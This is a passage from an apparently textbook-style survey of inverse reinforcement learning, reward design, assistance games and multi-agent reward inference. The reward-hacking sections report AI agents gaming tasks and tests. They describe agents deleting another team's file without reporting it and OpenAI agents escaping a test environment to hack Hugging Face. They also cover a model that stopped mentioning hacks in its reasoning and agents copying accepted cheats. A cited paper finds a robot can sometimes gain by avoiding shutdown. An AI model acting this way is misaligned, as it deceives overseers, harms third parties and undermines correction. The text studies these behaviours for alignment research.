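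Going beyond the demonstrations is also risky. If the three trips, from worst to best, took 20, 22 and 24 minutes, a reward for taking longer fits the ranking just as well, and a car trained on that reward might never arrive. Adding a slow trip with many hard stops, ranked last, would rule out that reward. Knox and colleagues' checks work on inferred rewards as well as written ones, so before training, the designer can compare the reward's scores for a completed trip, a parked car and a crash.

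Rankings can't correct a fault that the rankers share. In Ziebart and colleagues' survey, 11 of the 21 students said they liked driving above the speed limit, and only five disliked it. If these students both drove the trips and ranked them, the inferred reward function would probably reward speeding, and the designer would have to add a speeding penalty by hand.

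## Treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer meant

Any part of a hand-written reward can backfire, including a penalty. The standard example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for every unit of dirt it picks up. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook and points out that the best policy under this reward is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Suppose the floor has ten units of dirt, and the robot picks up one unit a minute and takes a minute to dump a full bag. In an hour, a robot that cleans the floor and stops earns 10 points, while one that keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up earns 55 and leaves half the dirt on the floor.

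The designer may have tested this reward on a robot that couldn't empty its own bag. That robot could earn points only by making the floor cleaner, so the reward worked. A later robot that had information about the test could treat the reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. A designer who wanted a clean floor could have written the same reward as one who wanted dirt in the bag, so the reward is weak evidence that the designer wants the robot to dump dirt.

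### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Language models have many chances to learn it because developers train them partly on written rewards, such as a point for a program that passes a set of tests.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. One agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

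The rates vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal reports 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates like these can be too low if the evaluators miss some cheating. For this reason, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which uses a language model to check records of agents' reasoning and actions, treats its own rates as lower bounds.

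Cheating can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports.

A penalty for cheating can itself be a faulty reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the model's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model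 didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacks, though it doesn't show that it caused the extra hacking. The designers wanted fewer hacks, but the training rewarded the model for not mentioning them.

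### Working backwards from the written reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a way for a robot to allow for such mistakes. In its example, an engineer named Alice has a robot that must reach a target. She expects it to encounter only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her reward gives the robot no reason to avoid it.

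Their central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer truly likes in the training environment. Let $w^*$ be the weights of Alice's true reward and $\tilde w$ the weights she writes down. Let $\tilde M$ be the training environment, and $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ the feature totals that a robot would produce there if it followed the written reward. Then

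$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)$$

This is softmax choice with a designer choosing among rewards instead of actions. The product $w^* \cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ is the value that Alice would place on the resulting behaviour, and $\beta$ represents how good she is at designing rewards. To infer the true weights, the robot combines this with a prior:

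$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\sum_{w'}\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi(w')\big)}$$

The sum covers every reward $w'$ that Alice might have written instead.

Suppose that in training the robot can reach the target by crossing either ten squares of dirt or six squares of grass. Alice writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt, −3 for each square of grass and 0 for anything else, so the robot takes the dirt route. The robot initially assigns probability 1 to dirt being worth −1 to her, and equal probabilities to grass being worth −1 or −3. To keep the calculation short, suppose also that the only other reward she could have written would have sent the robot over the grass.

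If grass were worth −1, Alice would prefer the grass route by 4 points. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that she would write a reward leading to the dirt route would be $1/(1+e^4)$, or about 1.8 per cent. If grass were worth −3, the chance would be over 99.9 per cent. The robot can therefore be about 98 per cent sure that grass is worth −3.

The robot learns nothing about lava. The training environment had none, so Alice would have been equally likely to write this reward whether lava was worth −20, 0 or 20 to her. If the robot thought these three values equally likely beforehand, it still does. Now suppose it has to choose between ten squares of dirt and a shortcut with four squares of dirt and two of lava.

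| True value of a lava square | Dirt route | Shortcut through lava |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | −44 |
| 0 | −10 | −4 |
| 20 | −10 | 36 |
| Average | −10 | −4 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally will cross the lava. So will a robot that is unsure about lava but maximises its expected reward, because the three possible values of lava average to zero. To make their robot cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the plausible rewards. The shortcut could reduce its reward by 44, while the dirt route reduces it by 10 whatever lava is worth, so this robot stays on the dirt.

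Such a robot would also avoid a square of gold if its training environment had contained no gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that robots will need to ask their designers about unfamiliar things.

Planning for the worst case also needs a baseline to measure plans against, because adding a constant to a reward can change which plan looks safest, even though it doesn't affect which plan is best in ordinary planning. In early tests, using the average features of the training behaviour as the baseline worked best. With this baseline, a robot in doubt would try to act as it had in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this worked well because their test maps resembled the training maps.

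The method also applies to reward hacking. Suppose a robot has two sensors that always agree during training about which squares are the target, and Alice's reward uses only one of them. In a new environment, that sensor mistakes lava for the target. A reward based on the other sensor would have produced the same training behaviour, so the robot should consider it just as likely to be what Alice meant. If the robot then plans for the worst case, it goes to a square that both sensors identify as the target.

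### Tests on maps with lava, and the cost of the calculation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. Robots that treated the written reward as evidence entered the lava less often than robots that took it literally.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. Both kinds of robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. It had no label for lava, so it could mistake a lava square for the target.

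No human designers took part in these experiments, and the model treats a designer's errors as random. Real errors can be systematic, as with the driving rewards that gave a crash a higher score than staying parked. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the robot could identify each terrain only by its colour, for example, perhaps no weighted sum of red, green and blue would express what Alice wanted.

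The calculation takes a lot of computation because it sums over every reward the designer might have written. If Alice could choose any of ten values for each of six weights, the sum would have a million terms. For each term, the robot would have to solve a planning problem to work out how it would have behaved under that reward. Statisticians call this kind of inference doubly intractable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses only a sample of the possible rewards. The second works out how the robot would behave in training under the written reward, then runs maximum entropy IRL on that behaviour as if it were a set of expert demonstrations. The more reliable the designer is assumed to be, the more demonstrations the method counts. The second approximation therefore treats a written reward as containing no more information than a demonstration of the behaviour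 it produced in training.

One way to get more information is to have the designer write several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, without having to make one reward work in all of them. The robot then combines the evidence:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \ldots, \tilde w_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

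The robot could learn about both grass and lava from one reward written for a map with grass and another written for a map with lava. Multiplying their likelihoods assumes that, given the true reward, each written reward depends only on its own environment. If the designer made the same mistake every time, the robot would become too confident.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) instead has the program repeatedly ask the designer to choose between candidate rewards, picking the questions whose answers should reveal the most about the true reward. The program can infer a reward more complicated than any of the candidates, so the designer can compare simple ones.

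*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly distinguishes the written reward from the true one. It assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, and that, given the true reward, the written one is independent of the environment the agent will face. The second assumption means the designer can't adjust the written reward for hazards specific to that environment.

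### Robots that help, and people who teach them

Alice could also stay and help her robot learn, which is the case *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers. It starts from an obvious problem with using ordinary IRL to build a helpful robot. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer that coffee is rewarding and then want coffee for itself, when we want it to help the person get coffee.

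Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the person and the robot the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. It depends on the state, both their actions, and $\theta$, which represents what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, while the robot has only a probability for each possible $\theta$, which it updates as it watches the person. This is a Markov game, an MDP in which the joint actions of several agents determine what happens next. Researchers now often call a Markov game with this setup an assistance game.

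*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the person has a reason to act informatively, because the robot will use what it learns to help. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the point with a game in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. The robot starts by considering every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and assumes the person will simply make the most valuable pair. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better.

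| The person makes | Value | The robot infers | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | $\theta$ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | $\theta$ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gains 4.1 on the second turn by giving up 0.02 on the first. The same calculation shows that the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

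A robot that expects an expert demonstration will take one of each to mean that the person values the two items exactly equally. If the robot instead knows it is being taught, it will infer only that $\theta$ is somewhere in that range, and that two staples mean $\theta$ is below 0.45. It still makes the same items as before in each case, so neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, and the pair of policies is an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the person doesn't behave as standard IRL assumes.

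Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared teaching with expert demonstration on a grid, using 500 randomly chosen rewards. A simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher visited more than one good area when doing so would tell the robot more about the reward. The robots used ordinary maximum entropy IRL in both cases, but those that learned from the teacher inferred the reward more accurately and then collected more reward.

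The robots learned best when they expected the demonstrator to be moderately reliable. If a robot expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different rewards lead it to expect the same path, so the demonstrator can't show which reward is right.

Real people seem to teach without being asked. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants did better on a recipe task with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that used standard IRL, and most preferred working with the first robot. One participant described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots. If so, the improvement came mainly from the robot interpreting that behaviour better.

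### Making assistance games larger

Games in which players have private information are usually very hard to solve. Assistance games are easier because only the person has private information, and that information never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one can find the best pair of policies by solving a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state. With 100 situations and 1,000 possible values of $\theta$, this problem has 100,000 hidden states. But the solution assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

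The number of hidden states also becomes unmanageable when people could want almost anything. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps someone build in the video game *Minecraft* without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals the person has. The assistant plans using a neural network's predictions of the person's actions and the reward. It outperformed assistants that used imitation learning or standard reinforcement learning, and in a study with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to complete a building. This shows that assistance games can work in settings much larger than small grids, though the goal here was always a building.

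Researchers have also hoped that uncertainty about the reward would lead robots to let people switch them off. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which is true and will stop the robot only when the action is bad, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 on average.

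This argument depends on what the owner knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a robot with information its owner lacks can sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the owner is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

### Learning from comparisons

The most widely used form of reward inference today is the one in the summarising experiment, where developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual formula is the one Brown and colleagues used for ranked demonstrations. If 75 per cent of people prefer the first of two answers, the odds are 3 to 1, so the first answer's reward is higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this approach to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement nobody could have demonstrated with the robot's body, from about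 900 comparisons of short clips.

As in the original IRL problem, developers of reward models treat human choices as noisy evidence of a hidden reward, then use the inferred reward to train an agent that can do better than the examples. Since people judge complete answers, the observer doesn't have to know how far ahead they plan. The observer still has to assume that their judgements reflect what they want, but human error and bias can make the two differ.

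In the usual version, developers ignore the uncertainty. They fit one reward model and train the language model as though the reward model's scores were correct, much as a literal-minded robot would treat Alice's reward as correct. The scores may be badly wrong for answers unlike those that people compared, and training tends to find such answers if they score well.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judges and fitting smaller reward models to its choices. As the researchers optimised harder for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. To limit this overoptimisation, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is a rough substitute for the caution of inverse reward design,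 which also favours behaviour close to that seen in training.

A single reward model also combines the preferences of people who disagree. If 60 per cent want short answers and 40 per cent want long ones, the formula gives short answers a reward 0.4 higher. A language model trained hard on that reward will give short answers to everyone. An assistance game would treat each user's preference as a separate unknown, which the assistant could learn by asking or by watching what the user does.

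### What reward has a language model absorbed?

Researchers can also infer a reward function from a trained language model's behaviour. Developers may know the reward they trained the model on without knowing what it learned to pursue, and Google's accidental penalty shows that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it learned.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes part of this inference simple. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model is

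$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + c(x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and $c(x)$, which we can't determine, is constant for each question. Suppose that the starting model gives answer A 20 per cent of the time and answer B 80 per cent, and that training changes these to 90 and 10 per cent. The odds of A have grown 36-fold. With $\beta = 0.1$, the inferred reward is higher for A than for B by $0.1 \times \log 36$, or about 0.36.

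Rafailov and colleagues (2023) built direct preference optimisation, the training method in the summarising experiment, on this formula. But as a description of what a model has learned, the formula has the same weakness as the button reward. It rewrites the change in the model's behaviour as a reward, and we can't tell from that reward whether A became more likely because it was accurate, polite or long.

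In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) applied IRL to language models of different sizes that had learned to avoid toxic language, looking for a reward that would also apply to new text. The inferred reward models predicted human preferences with up to 85 per cent accuracy. New models trained on the inferred rewards did about as well as the originals on toxicity tests, or better.

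This result is useful to anyone who wants to reproduce the training, but human preferences are an indirect check on what a model has learned. If a model had learned to avoid certain words instead of insults, a correct account of its reward would differ from human judgments whenever a polite sentence contained one of those words. Joselowitz and colleagues also found that several rewards could explain the same behaviour.

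Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) responded to this ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor* by using Bayesian IRL to infer a range of possible rewards, which narrowed as they added evidence in successive rounds. Their method also flags prompts unlike those in its data, for which the inferred reward isn't reliable, much as Alice's robot could identify lava as something her reward didn't cover.

An observer might want to know whether a model that writes programs has absorbed a reward for correct programs or for passing tests. On most tasks, the two rewards favour the same behaviour. They differ when a program can pass the tests without being correct, so evaluations that give agents a chance to cheat can work like the second environment in the button example.

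Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

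A fixed reward for passing tests doesn't easily explain these differences, since it would favour cheating whatever a teammate had done. Seeing a cheat accepted might instead have changed the agents' beliefs about the task, by suggesting that cheating was allowed. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so that belief can't be the whole explanation. Some may have just imitated the example they saw, in which case a model that copied their behaviour would predict the next cheat better than any reward for passing tests.

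## Inferring the rewards of agents who respond to one another

Vaid's agents changed their behaviour after seeing what a teammate did, and drivers, bidders and patrols also respond to one another. If an observer treats everyone but the demonstrator as part of the environment, the observer can mistake the demonstrator's reaction to someone else for a preference.

This could happen with the merging driver. The observer put the chance of a near miss at one in ten, so a driver who accelerated seemed to assign a near miss a penalty $c$ of at most 10. But one in ten is an average over all the cars that might be in the lane. Suppose this driver saw the other car slowing down to make room, which cut the chance to one in fifty. Accelerating is then worth $7.82 - 0.018c$, compared with 6.2 for braking, so the driver would accelerate with any penalty up to 90. The observer would mistake a sensible response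 to the other car for recklessness.

### Markov games

An assistance game is a Markov game in which the person and the robot share one reward. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) defines a general Markov game, in which each agent $i$ has its own actions and its own reward function. The agents act at the same time, and their joint actions determine both the next state, through $T(s'|s,a_1,\ldots,a_n)$, and each agent's reward, $R_i(s,a_1,\ldots,a_n)$. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Traffic falls between the shared-reward and zero-sum cases, since drivers compete for space but all want to avoid a crash.

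If the other agents never change their policies, agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP. Its reward for an action is then an average over what the others might do:

$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of every agent except $i$. Single-agent IRL can at best recover this average, which changes whenever the other agents change their behaviour, even if agent $i$'s reward function stays the same.

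A Markov game also has no single optimal policy for each agent, because the best policy depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore usually assume that the behaviour they observe is an equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing its own policy alone. The standard version is the Nash equilibrium, in which the agents choose independently and make no mistakes.

### Frequencies that depend on the other player's payoffs

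Suppose a guard can protect one of two sites, A or B, and an attacker strikes one of them without knowing where the guard is. The attacker gains $a$ at an unguarded A, $b$ at an unguarded B and nothing at a guarded site. The guard loses $x$ if the attacker strikes an unguarded A and $y$ if the attacker strikes an unguarded B. The guard protects A with probability $q$, and the attacker strikes A with probability $p$.

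A predictable guard would lose a site every time, and a predictable attacker would never succeed. In equilibrium both therefore choose at random, which makes it a mixed equilibrium. But a player has no reason to mix two actions unless they are worth the same, so

$$(1-q)\,a = q\,b \;\Rightarrow\; q = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad p\,x = (1-p)\,y \;\Rightarrow\; p = \frac{y}{x+y}$$

The attacker's payoffs determine how often the guard protects A, and the guard's losses determine how often the attacker strikes it. If $a = 3.5$, $b = 1.5$, $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, the guard protects A 70 per cent of the time and the attacker strikes it 25 per cent of the time. An observer who counted only attacks would conclude that the attacker prefers B, although A is worth more than twice as much to the attacker. If $a$ doubled, the attacker would still strike A 25 per cent of the time, while the guard would protect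 it 82 per cent of the time.

### Learning the attacker's payoffs by changing the guard

An observer who controls the guard can learn more by choosing $q$ and seeing how the attacker responds. Suppose that the attacker knows $q$ and uses softmax choice. The log-odds of striking A are then the difference between the two expected gains:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (1-q)\,a - q\,b$$

| Guard protects A | Attacker strikes A | Log-odds of striking A | What the observer learns |
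|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 73% of the time | 1 | $a - b = 2$ |
| 70% of the time | 50% of the time | 0 | $0.3a = 0.7b$ |

The first row alone would fit payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5, or 10 and 8. From the second row alone, an observer who ignored the guard would think the attacker was indifferent between the sites. Together, the two rows give $a = 3.5$ and $b = 1.5$. Changing one's own play can therefore reveal another player's payoffs, much as swapping the buttons revealed whether the two-state agent wanted to be in B.

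After 100 attacks at each setting, the estimate of $a$ would still have a margin of error of about 1.8 at 95 per cent confidence. With a larger change, in which the guard protected A 90 per cent of the time in the second period instead of 70, the margin would be about 1.1.

The attacker must also notice the change. Suppose the guard moves to 70 per cent but the attacker thinks it is 60. The attacker will then strike A 62 per cent of the time, and the observer will calculate that $a = 2.25$ and $b = 0.25$. These payoffs look plausible, but they make A worth nine times as much as B when the true ratio is 7 to 3.

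The observer could predict attacks at other values of $q$ without knowing the payoffs, because the log-odds fall in a straight line as $q$ rises. The payoffs become useful when something else changes. For example, if a second guard arrives and the two protect A 80 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, the attacker's log-odds will be $0.2 \times 3.5 - 0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.1$, so about 52 per cent of attacks will be on A. The observer can't get this forecast from the straight line, because a single $q$ no longer describes what the guards do.

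### How noisy the players are

The payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5 are in units of choice noise, so payoffs of 35 and 15 with ten times the noise would fit equally well. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed examine this problem in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), for two-player zero-sum games where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Earlier methods assumed that the observer knows the noise level. Virk and colleagues instead fix the overall size of the weights and infer the noise along with them. Scaling the attacker's two payoffs so that their squares add up to 1 gives 0.92 and 0.39, with a noise level of 0.26.

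They prove that this gives a unique answer as long as the features provide enough independent equations and the players don't choose completely at random. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. If the observer sets the wrong overall size, the payoffs and the noise are all wrong by the same factor, but the 7 to 3 ratio between the attacker's payoffs is still right. The observer can tell from that ratio which site the attacker values more, but not how much the attacker would give up to hit it.

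In a zero-sum game, an observer can also infer the rewards without varying anyone's play. If the guard loses exactly what the attacker gains and chooses with the same amount of noise, the two settle into a quantal response equilibrium, a softmax version of an equilibrium. The attacker then strikes A about 48 per cent of the time, and the guard protects it about 71 per cent of the time. Each player's frequency gives one equation for $a$ and $b$, so an observer who knows the noise level can solve for $a = 3.5$ and $b = 1.5$.

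### What one equilibrium leaves open

Most games aren't zero-sum, and in those games a single equilibrium may reveal very little about the payoffs. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that any behaviour is an equilibrium if the payoffs are the same whatever anyone does. This is the same ambiguity as the zero reward. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) show in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that games have a further ambiguity, because payoffs that fit the observed behaviour can change how the players would respond to one another.

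Their example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare. An observer sees both hunt the stag. The table gives the first hunter's payoffs, and the second hunter's mirror them.

| First hunter | Second hunter | True payoff | Another payoff that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 3 | 2 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | −1 |
| Hare | Stag | 0 | 2 |
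| Hare | Hare | 1 | −10 |

The observed behaviour implies only that the first hunter wouldn't do better by switching to hare while the second hunts the stag. Both columns satisfy this. But if the second hunter switches to hare, the first would do the same under the true payoffs and would carry on hunting the stag alone under the other payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the payoffs to fit every equilibrium of the original game, but note that finding even one equilibrium of a general Markov game takes too much computation.

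Softmax choice helps here too. Freihaut and Ramponi make one hunter's choices twice as noisy as the other's. With the true payoffs, the noisier hunter goes for the stag 78 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. An observer who knows both noise levels and that the hunters have the same payoffs can work out that stag beats hare by about 3 when the other hunter goes for the stag, and that hare beats stag by about 1 when the other goes for a hare. That rules out the misleading payoffs in the last column. The calculation works because the two hunters face partners who behave differently, which gives the same kind of variation as moving the guard. If the hunters were equally noisy and behaved alike, the observer would have one equation instead of two.

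In general, the observer can't separate a reward into its parts even with softmax choice. For two players with noise level $\lambda$, Freihaut and Ramponi derive

$$\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2|s)\,R_1(s,a_1,a_2) = \lambda\log\pi_1(a_1|s) + V_1(s) - \gamma\,E[V_1(s')]$$

The right-hand side has the same form as Cao and colleagues' formula for a single agent, and the values can again be chosen freely. The left-hand side is the first player's reward averaged over the second player's actions. If each player has ten actions, the first player's reward consists of 100 numbers in each state, but the first player's policy provides only nine independent numbers.

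Freihaut and Ramponi do find that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant when the game is zero-sum and the reward is a sum of two parts, one depending on each player's action. This excludes the guard and the attacker, because the attacker gains from striking A only when the guard is at B. When the reward splits this way, the immediate advantage of one action over another is the same whatever the opponent does. The players can still affect each other, but only through the states their actions lead to.

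The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of players. Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee requires samples in proportion to the number of combinations of the players' actions in each state. If each player has ten actions, two players have 100 combinations and five players have 100,000.

### Assuming an equilibrium

Methods differ mainly in how they describe rational play. In *Computational Rationalization*, an early approach, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) argued that a player can't simply maximise its own reward and has to anticipate how the others will act. They replaced optimality with low regret. A player's regret is the most it could gain on average by changing its actions according to some rule, such as taking the tunnel whenever it would have taken the bridge. An extended version of the paper (2013) assumes that players prefer joint behaviour with less regret, but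 not that they ever eliminate it.

The observer in Waugh and colleagues' method doesn't know how much weight the players give each feature, such as travel time or distance. The method therefore looks for a prediction with no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are. Many predictions usually qualify, and it picks the one with the highest entropy. The players may coordinate, as drivers do when they obey a traffic light, so their behaviour only has to be close to a correlated equilibrium. The observer must know the features of every combination of actions, including those nobody chose. The method covers only games in which each player acts once. The researchers used it to predict routes in a simulated traffic game and to study how regulation affected hotel chains in Texas.

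The payoffs are also difficult to compute. Goktas and colleagues use a two-part search, in which one part adjusts the payoffs to make the observed behaviour stable and the other looks for policy changes that would benefit a player. They prove that this finds suitable payoffs in a reasonable time for a large class of Markov games, if the observer can calculate or simulate what the players would earn under any candidate payoffs. Their method predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, but accurate price forecasts don't show that the inferred payoffs are those of the companies in the market.

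Yu and colleagues wanted to allow for mistakes, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't. In their model, players take turns revising their choices. Each sees the others' current choices and picks its own by softmax, and this continues until the frequencies of the joint choices stabilise. This is an idealisation, since players who move at the same time can't see each other's choices. To infer the rewards, Yu and colleagues train a classifier for each agent and split its score into a reward and a potential, as Fu, Luo and Levine did for a single agent. The observer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but the learners need an environment to practise in. In simulated tasks that mixed cooperation and competition, the inferred rewards correlated highly with the true ones.

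### One problem for each player

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid solving the whole game by holding every player but one to its observed policy, running single-agent IRL on the remaining player, and repeating this for each player. The observed behaviour must be an equilibrium, but it need not be the only one. In a Markov game, the observer must first copy the other players' policies, and the effect of copying errors can grow in proportion to the number of players and to the square of how far ahead they look.

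They tested the method on a game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary tries to push it away, and measured how much either player could still gain by changing its policy. The figure was 0.07 for their method, 0.03 for behaviour cloning and 41 for random play. They considered the first two roughly equal, so behaviour cloning was good enough when the players and the rules stayed the same.

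The method's weakness is easier to see in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards the same intersection. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, both get 0, and if both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. The method was applied to an equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. It inferred that the first driver gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the second driver does. With these payoffs the first driver would swerve even if the second swerved too, when going straight would be better, because the method treated a response to the other driver as a preference for swerving.

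Knowing the rules of the game can prevent this. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so a sensible bidder offers less than the item is worth to them, by an amount that depends on the rivals. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder with one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. A bid of $m$ wins with probability $m/8$ and earns $10 - m$ if it wins, so the best bid is 5. An observer who knows the rules and the rival's range can work back from a bid of 5 to infer that the item is worth 10. If the bidder then faces a weaker rival who never bids more than 4, they should offer just over 4, which is certain to win and earns about 6. Copying the old bid of 5 would earn 5.

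Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues ran a similar test with four simulated bidders. They inferred the first bidder's reward, then made the other three value the item less and measured how much the first bidder earned with each strategy.

| First bidder's strategy | Earnings against the original rivals | Earnings against weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play with the true value | 0.257 | 0.464 |
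| A copy of the original bidding | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Play based on a reward from a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Play based on a single inferred value | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network, which could represent almost any reward, did no better than the copy against the new rivals. The last strategy used the auction's rules and had to infer only how much the bidder valued the item on average, and it earned nearly as much as a bidder who knew the true value. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that an observer without such rules could watch the same agent play against different opponents, but they leave this for later work.

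### Players who think only a few steps ahead

An equilibrium requires players to anticipate one another correctly, which people often fail to do. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) assume instead that each player reasons to a limited depth. A level-0 player treats the others as stationary objects. A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and responds by softmax, a level-2 player expects level 1, and so on. The observer infers each player's level together with its reward, but must already know how a level-0 player behaves, how the players' actions change the world and which features their rewards depend on.

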